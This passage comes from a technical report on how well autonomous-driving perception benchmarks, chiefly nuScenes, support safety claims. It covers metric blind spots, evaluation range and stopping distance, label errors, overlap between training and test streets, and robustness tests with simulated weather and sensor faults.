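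The averages still hide large differences between classes. *MambaFusion* (2026) presents a camera-lidar detector with an AP of 93.4 for pedestrians, 90.1 for cars and 85.6 for traffic cones, but only 32.8 for construction vehicles. Construction vehicles make up 0.7% of the training annotations, compared with 31% for cars, and they vary in appearance, since an excavator looks little like a cement mixer. A robotaxi that meets roadworks every day would need a much higher AP on that class.

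### Errors that count the same

The scoring program treats all objects in a class alike. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, tested this by deleting five vehicles from each nuScenes scene and scoring what was left. In separate runs they deleted the nearest, farthest, fastest or slowest vehicles, and NDS stayed roughly the same in every case. Similarly, a false car detected directly ahead lowers the score about as much as one 30 metres behind.

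A missed pedestrian in the car's path therefore has almost no effect on the score. The 6,019 validation keyframes contain about 42,000 pedestrian boxes, at the dataset's average of 7 per keyframe. If half of them are close enough to count, a detector that misses one pedestrian for four keyframes, or two seconds, while the car drives towards her loses about 0.02 points of pedestrian AP. That lowers its mAP by 0.002 points and its NDS by 0.001, and papers report these scores to one decimal place. Missing a pedestrian standing outside a shop for four keyframes would lower the scores by the same amount.

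### Evaluation range and stopping distance

The score also ignores distant objects, whether or not the detector finds them. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the nuScenes protocol counts vehicles only up to 50 metres away, pedestrians and two-wheelers up to 40 metres, and cones and barriers up to 30 metres. The open-source library d3d contains the same limits and labels them as the settings of the 2019 challenge.

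A car needs to detect an obstacle before it comes within stopping distance. With a reaction time of t seconds and braking at a m/s², a car travelling at v m/s needs:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

With a reaction time of one second and braking of 7 m/s², the distance is 28 metres at 50 km/h and 97 metres at 110 km/h. Solving the formula for speed gives the fastest a car could travel and still stop within each limit:

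| Objects | Evaluation range | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, trucks, buses, trailers, construction vehicles | 50 m | 73 km/h |
| Pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles | 40 m | 64 km/h |
| Traffic cones, barriers | 30 m | 53 km/h |

These speeds assume a dry road and a detector that finds the object as soon as it comes into range. If the road is wet and the car brakes at only 4 m/s², stopping from 50 km/h takes 38 metres, which is almost the whole range for pedestrians.

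The evaluation ranges are adequate for city streets, but NDS provides no evidence about the longer distances that matter most on a motorway. A car at 110 km/h covers 30 metres in about one second, so a detector that first detects the cones around a lane closure at that distance does so too late, but it can still get a perfect score. Fong and colleagues note that robotaxis have begun to use highways, where perception has to work at longer range, and that nuScenes contains only urban and suburban roads.

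Other benchmarks cover longer ranges. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* task scores 26 categories up to 150 metres, enough to stop from about 140 km/h under the same assumptions. The matching problem recurs at longer ranges. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University compared a camera detector with a lidar detector on nuScenes objects 50 to 80 metres away. The camera detector's boxes looked better, but it scored poorly because the four standard matching distances are very strict at that range. The students proposed a tolerance that grows with distance.

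### Late detections and gaps in tracking

NDS does not measure timing, because the scoring program evaluates each keyframe separately. The nuScenes tracking benchmark is a better guide to timing, because a tracker links detections of the same object over time under one identity.

The main tracking metric is average multi-object tracking accuracy (AMOTA). For each recall level r, the program calculates:

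accuracy = max(0, 1 − (identity switches + false detections + misses − (1 − r) × P) / (r × P))

P is the number of annotated objects. At a recall of 80%, a tracker misses 20% of objects by definition, so the formula subtracts those misses from the error count. If P is 1,000 and the tracker makes 100 false detections and 20 identity switches at that recall, its accuracy is 1 − 120/800, or 85%. AMOTA is the average of this accuracy over 40 recall levels.

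Two further metrics measure time directly. Track initialisation duration is the time from an object's first annotation to the tracker's first detection of it. Longest gap duration is the longest period during which the tracker loses the object. If the tracker never finds it, both equal the full length of the track. In the 2019 results, the order of the trackers depends on the metric:

| Tracker | AMOTA | Initialisation | Longest gap |
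|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (lidar) | 55.0 | 0.96 s | 1.38 s |
| Megvii (lidar) | 15.1 | 1.97 s | 3.74 s |
| PointPillars (lidar) | 2.9 | 4.57 s | 5.93 s |
| MonoDIS (camera) | 1.8 | 1.41 s | 3.35 s |

MonoDIS has the lowest AMOTA of the four trackers, but it picks up objects sooner than Megvii and loses them for less time. Caesar and colleagues suggest that camera detectors may be less likely to miss an object for long, even if they are less accurate overall. At 50 km/h, a car travels 13 metres in the 0.96 seconds that the Stanford tracker needs on average to pick up an object.

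These two metrics are closer to the evidence needed for a safety claim, but they are still limited. Keyframes are half a second apart, so the metrics can't measure shorter delays. They are also averaged over every track, including distant parked cars, so an average of one second can include a pedestrian the tracker took four seconds to find.

### Weighting errors by danger

Researchers have proposed several ways to give dangerous errors more weight. The simplest is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance, so an object 10 metres away counts four times as much as one 40 metres away. This doesn't account for whether the object is in the car's path, so a parked car beside the lane would count more than a child in the lane further ahead.

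A second approach uses time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, a pedestrian standing in the lane 28 metres ahead is two seconds away. A tester could report recall only for objects with a short time to collision. *Risk Ranked Recall*, a 2021 proposal by Ayoosh Bansal and colleagues, sorts objects into three ranks by collision risk and reports recall for each.

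It is hard to choose a cutoff for time to collision. Under the braking assumptions above, a car can stop before a stationary object only if the time to collision is at least 1 + v/14 seconds, with v in m/s. That is 2.0 seconds at 50 km/h and 3.2 seconds at 110 km/h, so a fixed limit of two seconds would leave out objects that a fast car already has to brake for. Time to collision also depends on predictions of how road users will move. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb isn't on a collision course until she steps out, and by then the detector should already have found her. Careful human drivers recorded nuScenes, so it contains few objects with a very short time to collision.

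Philion and colleagues instead let a planner decide which errors matter. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), compares two plans for the same moment, one based on the annotated boxes and one on the detector's boxes. The planner is a neural network that takes in a map and the boxes from the past two seconds. For each quarter of a second over about the next four seconds, it estimates the probability that the car will be in each 0.3-metre square of the road. The team trained it on 1.2 million trajectories of vehicles in nuScenes. PKL adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

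PKL = sum over future times of Σ P × ln(P/Q)

Here P is the probability of a square given the annotated boxes, and Q is its probability given the detected ones. PKL is 0 for a perfect detector, and larger values are worse.

In a simplified case with only two squares, "stop" and "continue", the planner gives stopping a probability of 90% when a pedestrian is ahead. If the detector misses her, the probability falls to 10%, and the sum is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car and the probability falls only to 88%, the sum is 0.002.

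When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles by distance and speed, PKL rose most for near and fast ones. They also showed online workers 75 scenes and asked which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, workers agreed with PKL over NDS. The team used only cases where the two metrics disagreed, and added the errors artificially. The workers had no special knowledge of driving systems, and some of their comments suggest that they misunderstood the task. The study is evidence that PKL matches ordinary intuition about danger better than NDS does, but it didn't measure driving safety.

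PKL's main weakness is that it depends on the planner. If the planner would have ignored a pedestrian, missing her doesn't affect the score. The planner's most probable square was correct only 19% of the time and was on average 1.27 metres from the car's true position. PKL also measures how much a plan changes, regardless of direction. In the two-square example, an invented pedestrian that raises the probability of stopping from 10% to 90% also gives 1.76, although an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than a collision. The nuScenes benchmark has reported PKL alongside NDS since 2020, but NDS is still its main metric.

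### Which scores agree with driving

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well such scores match driving results. They trained eight types of lidar detector in CARLA and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, for 16 detectors in total. They ran each detector on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in heavy traffic, with the same planner and controller. The simulator gave the planner the true lane position and traffic light states, so differences in driving came from the detections of other road users.

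The team correlated each detection score with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for infractions. A correlation of 1 means that the two measures change in exact proportion. The correlations below omit their signs.

| Detection measure | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision (by overlap) | 0.805 | 0.903 |
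| Change in planned path, average | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in planned path, end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

NDS came first on both. Like PKL, the two measures of change in the planned path compare plans made with true and detected boxes, but they use the distance between the paths instead of probabilities. They did worse than NDS even though they used the same planner that drove the car. Schreier and colleagues concluded that testers shouldn't rely on planner-based metrics alone. They didn't test PKL, so the result is stronger evidence against such metrics in general than against it.

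Weighting by inverse distance raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study, but lowered the correlation with the driving score. The team attributes the rise to the many collisions that happen when the detector misses something directly ahead, and the drop to the weighting favouring overcautious cars that complete less of the route. For a claim about collisions, the weighted version looks like the better choice.

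The differences between the measures are less certain than the table suggests, because each correlation is based on 16 detectors. With 16 points, the usual 95% interval is about 0.62 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.852, and 0.47 to 0.92 for 0.784. The detectors also varied widely in quality, since half of them were only half trained, and a score that separates poor detectors from good ones may not separate two good ones whose NDS differs by a single point. The NDS used for these correlations also differed slightly from the standard version, with a single matching distance of 1 metre and no attribute error.

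Schreier and colleagues found no earlier safety-weighted metric, including the collision-risk approach of *Risk Ranked Recall*, whose designers had shown that it tracks driving performance more closely than mAP.

### Whether NDS supports safety

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* says NDS "directly supports 'Safety'" by measuring how well a system detects objects. The OECD says it doesn't vet or endorse the catalogue's entries.

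The CARLA experiment partly supports the statement, since detectors with a higher NDS had fewer collisions. But the word "directly" is wrong, because two detectors can have the same NDS when one misses pedestrians in the car's path and the other misses parked cars. The catalogue also states that NDS supports robustness because it covers a variety of conditions. NDS includes night and rain scenes but averages them with all the others, so a detector that fails at night can still get a good score.

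NDS is suited to comparing detectors on the same recordings. It can't establish a claim like the one about central Boston in the previous section, that a system fails to detect a pedestrian in its path for more than half a second fewer than once per 100,000 km. A tester could measure such misses more directly from the same data by fixing the confidence threshold that the car will use and counting every pedestrian in its path, within stopping distance, whom the detector misses in two consecutive keyframes. But the validation scenes cover only about 13 km, which is far too short to test a rate of one miss per 100,000 km.

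## Checking what the dataset covers, labels and repeats

More driving narrows the uncertainty around a failure rate, but it doesn't fix a dataset's other weaknesses. The recordings may lack situations that the car will meet, the labels may be wrong or incomplete, and the test scenes may show streets that also appear in the training data. A tester can check coverage, labels and repeats, in that order, before relying on a score. nuScenes is a good example because its makers have described in detail how they built it, including its faults.

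### Coverage: what the recordings contain

The tester first counts the scenes that match each part of the operational design domain in the claim. Caesar and colleagues give the shares of all 40,000 keyframes. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a paper about drawing road maps from camera images, gives the number of validation scenes in three of the four districts. The other scene counts below come from subtraction or from the shares.

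| Condition | Share of all keyframes | Validation scenes (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55% | 77 |
| Singapore, One North | 21.5% | 35 |
| Singapore, Queenstown | 13.5% | 23 |
| Singapore, Holland Village | 10% | 15 |
| Rain | 19.4% | about 29 |
| Night | 11.6% | about 17 |

The rain and night counts assume that the validation scenes resemble the whole dataset. This is reasonable because the makers chose, from many possible splits, the one that best balanced rain, night and the two cities. A claim about dry streets in central Boston by day would rest on at most 77 validation scenes, or 26 minutes of driving, in and around the Seaport district. The nuScenes recordings cover only about 5 km² in total (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023, *Localization Is All You Evaluate*). Argoverse 2 covers 17 km² in six US cities.

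The table doesn't show how often two conditions coincide. If rain and darkness were independent, about 2% of keyframes, or three validation scenes, would have both. The true number could be zero, so the tester should count these scenes using each scene's written description. The traffic is also slow, with moving cars averaging 24 km/h and moving bicycles 14 km/h.

When difficult scenes make up a small share of a dataset, the overall score can hide a large weakness. Caesar and colleagues scored three early detectors on the night scenes alone. Compared with the full validation set, mAP was 36% lower for the lidar detector PointPillars and 55% and 58% lower for two camera detectors. Seventeen night scenes are too few for a precise estimate, and datasets made for bad conditions give better evidence, but drops this large are hard to attribute to chance.

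The tester also needs to know which objects are labelled. Annotators labelled 23 classes, with about 10,000 boxes in the most common class for every box in the rarest, compared with 36 to 1 in KITTI. Cars make up roughly a third of the boxes, which implies only about 40 boxes for ambulances, the rarest class. A single ambulance in view throughout one 20-second scene would account for that many.

The nuScenes team merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, so 14 of the 23 classes became the ten that the detection score uses. The other nine don't count at all:

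- ambulances and police cars
- wheelchairs, pushchairs and personal mobility devices
- animals and debris
- bicycle racks and objects that people push or pull

Merging labels also hides some failures. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all count as pedestrians, so a detector could be much worse at finding children without any visible effect on its score. The files still contain the original labels, so a tester can count how many of the annotated children or wheelchair users the detector reported as any kind of road user.

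Coverage also depends on how people chose the scenes. The nuScenes team picked its scenes by hand, so they include no uniform sample from which a tester could estimate how common a situation is. For nuImages, a separate set of 93,000 labelled photographs, the team picked about 75% of the images because they were difficult for a detector and sampled the rest uniformly.

### Labels: what the annotation rules remove

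The nuScenes annotators kept a box only if at least one lidar or radar point fell inside it, reasoning that other objects were probably hidden or far away. But the rule can also exclude objects within the scored range. The lidar spreads 32 beams over a vertical angle of 40 degrees, so neighbouring beams are about 1.3 degrees apart, which leaves vertical gaps of about 90 centimetres at 40 metres. A person lying on the road at that distance could fall between two beams and get no box, unless a radar point landed on them.

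If a camera detector finds a person the annotators left out, the result is scored as a false detection, but there is no penalty for missing that person. This favours lidar detectors, which tend to miss the same objects the annotators left out.

Lidar and radar sometimes return points from objects that no camera can see, and the score then penalizes a camera-only detector for missing them. Fong and colleagues describe this penalty as unfair. Each box has a visibility rating, so a tester can report recall separately for clearly visible objects. Caesar and colleagues used the rating when they trained a camera detector, leaving out boxes that were less than 40% visible.

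Beyond the lidar's range, annotators used radar to estimate an object's distance, the camera to estimate its sideways position and, often, the typical size of such a vehicle to estimate its length. Most of these boxes lie outside the scored range. Extending that range would mean scoring detectors against labels that are partly estimates, and comparing a radar-based detector with positions from its own sensor.

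The processing of the recordings removes other failures from the test:

- **Timing.** The makers required the camera and lidar to match within 15 milliseconds and discarded scenes that didn't. In the remaining data, nearly all offsets are within 5 milliseconds, which is 5 centimetres of travel at 36 km/h. A fault that delayed the camera by 100 milliseconds would misplace objects by a metre at that speed, but nuScenes contains no such fault.
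- **Calibration.** Engineers measured the exact position and angle of each sensor about twice a week, and corrected the values by hand if lidar points and images didn't line up. A car in service may drive for months with a camera that has shifted slightly.
- **Cropping.** The makers cut the top 300 of 1,200 pixel rows from each image because that area is generally not relevant to driving. With a level camera 1.5 metres above the ground, a traffic light 5 metres high leaves the cropped image at a distance of about 13 metres instead of 7.
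- **Motion correction.** A lidar turn takes 50 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres. Software in the car corrected the points for this movement, and the files contain only the corrected version. Testers therefore can't find out how a detector copes with raw points or a faulty correction.
- **Blurring.** To protect privacy, software blurred faces and number plates in the images. It did so only where an annotated person or vehicle was present, so a blurred patch could tell a camera detector that there is a labelled object there. Testers could check this by blurring random patches and counting the false detections.

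Zheng and colleagues tested how calibration errors affect systems that draw lane lines and road edges from camera images. They added random errors to the recorded camera angles and positions. A system that relied on these values scored 26.7 mAP without errors, 12.8 with the largest angle errors and 7.5 with the largest position errors. Their own system doesn't use the values, so its score didn't change. The experiment altered only the recorded values, though. If a camera physically moved, its images would change too, which could also affect their system.

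### Labels: how many are wrong

Scale AI, which made the annotations, checked them in several rounds but hasn't published its procedure. The nuScenes team then reviewed the size and class of every tracked object and the position, heading and attributes of every box. They also found several missing annotations by watching a video of each scene with the boxes drawn in. Neither group published an error rate, and there appears to be no independent estimate for nuScenes, though evidence from similar datasets gives some idea of what to expect.

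Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four image datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from 50 cities. They asked annotators to mark every object they could see, in three rounds that each added to the earlier marks. Other annotators drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then judged its class. Experts measured the remaining errors by searching for missing objects in 600 randomly chosen KITTI images and all 500 Cityscapes validation images.

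| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes in the original | 39,597 | 62,649 |
| Boxes after relabelling | 63,348 | 65,856 |
| Visible objects missing from the original | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| Visible objects still missing after relabelling | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| **Large, clear objects only, as a share of original boxes** | | |
| Missing boxes | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Misaligned boxes | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Wrong classes | 1.2% | 0.1% |

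KITTI's 41.5% makes its labels look worse than they are. Its makers deliberately left some areas unlabelled and told testers to ignore them, but Penquitt and colleagues counted every visible object. The last three rows cover objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class most annotators agreed on. Among these objects, the labels are much better, and KITTI's most common error is misaligned boxes.

Missing labels lower the score of a good detector. Suppose annotators labelled 100 pedestrians and overlooked 10 more. A perfect detector reports all 110, and the scoring program counts the 10 unlabelled ones as false detections. If those 10 are spread evenly over the confidence levels, precision stays at about 91% and AP under the nuScenes rules is about 90. A detector that reported only the 100 labelled pedestrians would score 100.

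Penquitt and colleagues found that scores depend strongly on label quality, but the ranking of detectors stays largely the same. Imperfect labels are therefore a smaller problem for comparing two detectors than for estimating how often one of them misses a pedestrian.

Boxes can also be in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines Argoverse 2 and a truck dataset, MAN TruckScenes. A lidar hits different objects at different moments of its turn, so a box drawn around the points on a fast car may not show where the car was at the labelled time. The researchers moved the boxes so that each vehicle followed a physically possible path consistent with the sensor data. Some original boxes were off by up to 2.5 metres, the distance a vehicle at 90 km/h travels during one turn of a lidar spinning ten times a second.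 Fast-moving objects had the largest errors.

The label corrections changed benchmark results by more than the usual gap between a new leading method and the previous one. A lead of one or two points on uncorrected labels is therefore weak evidence that a detector is better.

nuScenes probably has smaller errors of this kind, because its lidar turns 20 times a second and the traffic is slow. A car at the average speed of 24 km/h moves 33 centimetres during one turn, which sets a rough upper limit on the error for a typical moving car. But this is still more than the 23-centimetre average position error of EA-LSS, one of the best detectors on nuScenes, so label errors could account for part of the difference between top detectors.

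Some annotation errors are easy to find with a program. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) describes one that checks only the annotation files for violations of simple rules, such as a box of an impossible size or an object above the horizon. It flagged 35,931 of 1,651,208 annotation elements (2.18%) that human reviewers had already checked. The researchers inspected every flag and found that all of them were correct for six types of error. The horizon rule assumes flat ground, so it can raise false alarms on hills. The program can't find missing boxes because it doesn't use the images or lidar points. To find those, a tester has to review a random sample of scenes by hand, as Penquitt and colleagues did.

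### Repeats: whether the test streets were in the training data

The nuScenes team kept each drive within one set, so no moment appears in both training and test data. But the cars drove the same few streets many times. Lilja and colleagues calculated that 79.4% of nuScenes validation keyframes and 85.5% of test keyframes lie within 5 metres of a training keyframe. For Argoverse 2, the shares are 45.0% and 41.9%.

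Lilja and colleagues studied how testing on the same streets used for training affects online mapping, in which a system draws the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from its sensor data. These features stay in place between drives, so a system can recognise a building and reproduce the road layout next to it instead of working out the layout from current sensor data. In one example, the MapTR system drew a side road that was hidden in every camera image. When the researchers trained it on other streets, it no longer drew the road.

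The team divided the data in two new ways. In the Near split, the training and test streets are in the same cities but don't overlap, apart from about 1% of keyframes near the boundaries. The Far split keeps whole districts for testing. For example, a system trains on Boston and One North and is tested on Queenstown and Holland Village.

On the Near split, MapTRv2, the best camera-based system in the comparison, dropped from 72.7 mAP to 26.2. A version that also used lidar dropped from 65.8 to 20.1. The average loss was more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2. On the Far split, MapTRv2 scored 21.4.

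Another experiment points to memorisation rather than new streets simply being harder. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, where the test returns to the training streets, but by at most 0.7 on the Near split, where it doesn't.

Some conclusions about how to design these systems changed too:

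- **Top-down view.** A mapping system has to convert camera images into a view from above. Earlier tests of MapTR had favoured a method called GKT. On the Near split, another method, BEVFormer, scored 20.6 against GKT's 19.0, and the differences between methods were too small to identify a winner.
- **Depth training.** Developers had improved MapTRv2 from 56.6 to 59.8 mAP by also training it to estimate distances. This brought no significant gain on the Near split of nuScenes, and on Argoverse 2 the score was 48.8 with or without it.

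The order of the systems stayed largely the same. Lilja and colleagues concluded that nuScenes is too small for training current online mapping systems.

### Whether the overlap affects object detection

The argument for keeping the original split is that cars and pedestrians move, so a detector can't learn from one drive where they will be on another. Fong and colleagues consider it acceptable, and even desirable, for a detector to adapt closely to a particular area, because nuScenes represents a robotaxi that operates in a fixed area. However, they discourage using the original split for mapping. Zheng and colleagues use the Near split for mapping and the original one for object detection, because they consider overlap less of a problem for moving objects.

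This argument is weaker for objects that stay in place. Barriers and traffic cones, two of the ten scored classes, can stand at the same roadworks for weeks, and the team collected the data over six months. A detector could also learn that a particular statue or postbox isn't a person, which would reduce its false detections on that street but nowhere else. None of the mapping experiments measures how large these effects are. Caesar and colleagues found that detectors scored only 1% to 8% lower in Singapore than on the whole validation set, but those detectors had also trained on data from Singapore.

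Whether the overlap matters therefore depends on where the system is claimed to work. If a robotaxi company trains its system on the district it serves, a test on the same streets is fair. If the claim covers streets the system has never seen, the tester should retrain the detector on the Near split and report the difference, especially for barriers and cones.

### How 2026 papers report both splits

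Several mapping papers now report results on separate streets as well as on the original split. The nuScenes mAP figures below come from Zheng and colleagues. The StreamMapNet split is an earlier attempt to separate the streets. Thomas Roddick and Roberto Cipolla devised it, and the StreamMapNet paper later adopted it.

| System | Original (79.4% overlap) | StreamMapNet (2.1%) | Near (0.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
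| MapLightning | 77.7 | 45.8 | 35.3 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 40.3 | 27.5 |
| StreamMapNet | 63.4 | 33.9 | 26.1 |
| DAMap | 62.8 | not given | 25.5 |
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | not given | 26.7 |

MapLightning leads MapTracker by 1.6 points on the original split and 7.8 on the Near split, so the original split greatly understated MapLightning's advantage. But MapTracker's lead over StreamMapNet shrinks from 12.7 points to 1.4. The last three systems also change order, though their scores are so close that this may be chance.

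Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026), in *AerialFusionMapNet*, present a system that combines the car's cameras with aerial photographs. Overlap is a particular problem here because the aerial photograph of a street is identical in training and testing. Their system scores 84.4 mAP on the original split and 54.7 on a geographically separate one. They also divided the original validation keyframes by how much of the surrounding area the training data covered:

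| Area covered by training data | Keyframes | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 5,295 | 87.2 |
| Between 20% and 80% | 441 | 62.8 |
| At most 20% | 283 | 54.0 |

The last group has only about seven scenes' worth of keyframes, but its score is close to the 54.7 on the separate split. Any tester can do this check without training a new model, and it would work for object detectors too.

Figures from different papers may not be comparable. Zheng and colleagues list MapTracker at 76.1 on the original split, while Lengerer and colleagues list it at 71.4. Neither paper explains the difference, so a reader who needs an exact comparison should run the systems under the same conditions.

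### The makers' own assessment

Fong and colleagues count the 1,000 short scenes among the strengths of nuScenes, because many short scenes are easier to divide into balanced sets than a few long drives. As support, they report the correlation between validation and test results across the detectors they compared, which is 99.7% for nuScenes, 89.8% for Waymo's dataset and 82.4% for KITTI. This is good evidence that the nuScenes validation and test sets resemble each other, but both overlap heavily with the training data, so it doesn't show that either resembles an unfamiliar street.

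The nuScenes paper also defends using a single ranking. KITTI lists separate results for each class and level of difficulty, and most papers compare only the results for cars at medium difficulty. The nuScenes ranking uses one score for all ten classes, so developers can't pick the figure that suits them. To support a safety claim, however, a tester needs results by class, distance and condition, which the ranking's default view leaves out.

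The faults they describe include several that affect particular uses of the data:

- The maps contain no ground height, so on a slope the map lines don't line up with the camera images. Errors from joining maps of several drives add smaller shifts.
- The radar's speed readings sometimes point in slightly wrong directions.
- Choosing scenes by hand makes the dataset less useful for research on how to select training data automatically, because people have already removed the dull scenes.

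Some users have reported that the lidar and camera data don't match. Fong and colleagues checked examples and found that the usual cause is the sensors' different positions, which make the same object appear in slightly different places. They recommend that future datasets concentrate on rare situations, which they say cause most accidents involving automated vehicles.

### A checklist for any driving dataset

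1. Count the scenes for each place, weather condition and time of day in the claim, and for the combinations that matter.
2. List the classes that the score merges or leaves out, and test the important ones separately.
3. Find out which objects annotators were told to skip, and whether the rule favours one type of sensor.
4. List the scenes that the makers discarded and the corrections they applied, and name the faults that the test therefore can't reveal.
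5. Run automatic checks on the labels, then search a random sample of scenes for missing and misplaced boxes.
6. Measure how many test keyframes lie within 5 metres of a training keyframe, and score the others separately.
7. If the claim covers new streets, retrain on a geographically separate split and report both results.

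## Testing bad weather, new places and rare objects with recorded data

An audit often shows that a dataset has few recordings of the conditions a safety claim covers. nuScenes, for example, has few night scenes and hardly any ambulances. Recording more is slow, so testers add artificial weather or faults to clean frames, test a detector on a dataset recorded in another place, or search a large archive for rare events.

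### Adding weather and faults to clean frames

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, wrote programs that damage recordings in 27 ways, which they call corruptions. These include snow, fog, glare, image noise, missing lidar points and sensors that are out of sync. The team applied them at five levels of severity to the validation scenes of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's dataset. The street and the traffic stay the same, so each frame gives a paired test in which only the damage differs. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses the 27 corruptions to measure robustness.

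Fog shows how such a program works. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, a benchmark with eight lidar corruptions, calculate the strength of the returning echo as:

echo in fog = echo in clear air × e^(−2αR)

R is the distance in metres, and α measures how quickly the fog weakens light. The program also calculates the echo from the fog itself. If this echo is stronger than the one from the object, the program replaces the point on the object with a false point in the fog.

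Dong and colleagues' lidar fog levels range from α = 0.005 to α = 0.06, which correspond to visibility of about 600 metres and 50 metres. An echo from a car 40 metres away keeps 67% of its strength in the thinnest fog and less than 1% in the thickest. For the camera images, the team used an image-editing library's preset fog levels and added a grey layer. The camera levels are not matched to the lidar levels, so a detector that uses both sensors may get thin fog from one and thick fog from the other.

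Sensor faults are easier to imitate than weather because a dead camera or a blocked lidar beam delivers no data, so the tests need no model of light or weather. RoboBEV, a benchmark of eight camera corruptions at three severities, switches off two, four or five of the six nuScenes cameras (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*). To imitate dust or insects on a lidar, Kong and colleagues delete all the points from randomly chosen beams.

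### How robustness scores work

Dong and colleagues report the share of its clean score that a detector loses:

relative corruption error = (clean score − corrupted score) / clean score

Xie and colleagues use two measures. The resilience rate is the average NDS over the three severities divided by the clean NDS, so it shows how much of its score a detector keeps. The corruption error compares the detector with a fixed baseline, a camera detector called DETR3D:

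corruption error = sum of (1 − NDS) / sum of (1 − NDS of DETR3D)

Both sums run over the three severities, with NDS written as a fraction. A value below 100% means that the detector beats the baseline on damaged data. The two measures can disagree:

| Camera detector | Clean NDS | Resilience rate | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 70.8% | 100% |
| BEVFormer (base) | 51.7 | 60.4% | 98.0% |

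BEVFormer loses more of its score than DETR3D on corrupted images but still does slightly better on them, with an average NDS of about 31 against 30. The camera detector with the highest resilience rate, 76.9%, has a clean NDS of only 26.2, so its corrupted score is about 20. A car needs a detector that works well in fog, regardless of how well it works in sunshine, so readers should ask for the corrupted score itself.

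Averages over severity levels are also a weak guide to risk, because they give thick fog the same weight as thin fog, however often each occurs. The levels also differ between benchmarks. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) applies several corruptions to both the camera and the lidar data of nuScenes at three levels, which *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes as mild noise, medium distortion and extreme failure. Level 3 is the most severe in *MultiCorrupt* but the middle of Dong and colleagues' scale.

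The name "nuScenes-C" doesn't identify a single test, because Dong and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Kong and colleagues each use it for their own damaged version of nuScenes. Even results on the same version may not be comparable. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) lists published scores averaged over five severities beside its own scores at severity 2, and warns that rankings across the two sets of scores are only rough context.

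### The largest drops for each type of sensor

The table shows how much mAP three detectors lost in Dong and colleagues' nuScenes test, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | −86% | −6% | −8% |
| Rain | −40% | −5% | −3% |
| Fog | −21% | −26% | −21% |
| Random noise in images | −64% | not tested | −6% |
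| Narrower lidar field of view | not tested | −65% | −60% |
| Errors in motion correction | not tested | −81% | −60% |
| Camera and lidar out of step | not tested | not tested | −28% |

Snow degrades the camera detector most, and errors in motion correction degrade the lidar detector most. The lidar detector's weakness doesn't show up in the original recordings because their points are already corrected for the car's movement. But the size of the performance drop depends on how large an error the designers chose. The added noise typically shifts a point 40 metres away by about 0.8 metres at the mildest level and about 4 metres at the strongest.

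Part of the loss from the narrower field of view is unavoidable. At the highest severity, the lidar covers only the 90 degrees ahead, but the scoring program still counts objects behind and beside the car, where a lidar-only detector has no data.

A detector that uses both cameras and lidar can depend too heavily on one of them. When Xie and colleagues blacked out all the camera images for BEVFusion, its mAP fell only from 68.5 to 62.5. When they kept the images but only the lidar points in the 90 degrees ahead, its mAP fell to 7.9. A version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone scored 35.6, so the images held useful information that the combined detector had not learned to use without full lidar coverage. In artificial darkness, the combined detector did slightly worse than the lidar-only version (an NDS of 67.9 against 69.3). Having a second sensor is therefore weak evidence of a backup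 until the detector has been tested with the main sensor switched off.

Averages over classes can hide the worst result. On KITTI, artificial fog lowered the car AP of PV-RCNN, a lidar detector, from 84.4 to 79.5, while its pedestrian AP fell from 54.5 to 0.7.

### Whether artificial weather predicts real weather

The nuScenes recordings include real rain, so Dong and colleagues could compare it with their artificial version:

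| Detector | Sunny scenes | Real rain | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer (cameras) | 41.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 56.0 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| BEVFusion (both) | 67.2 | 68.7 | 66.1 |

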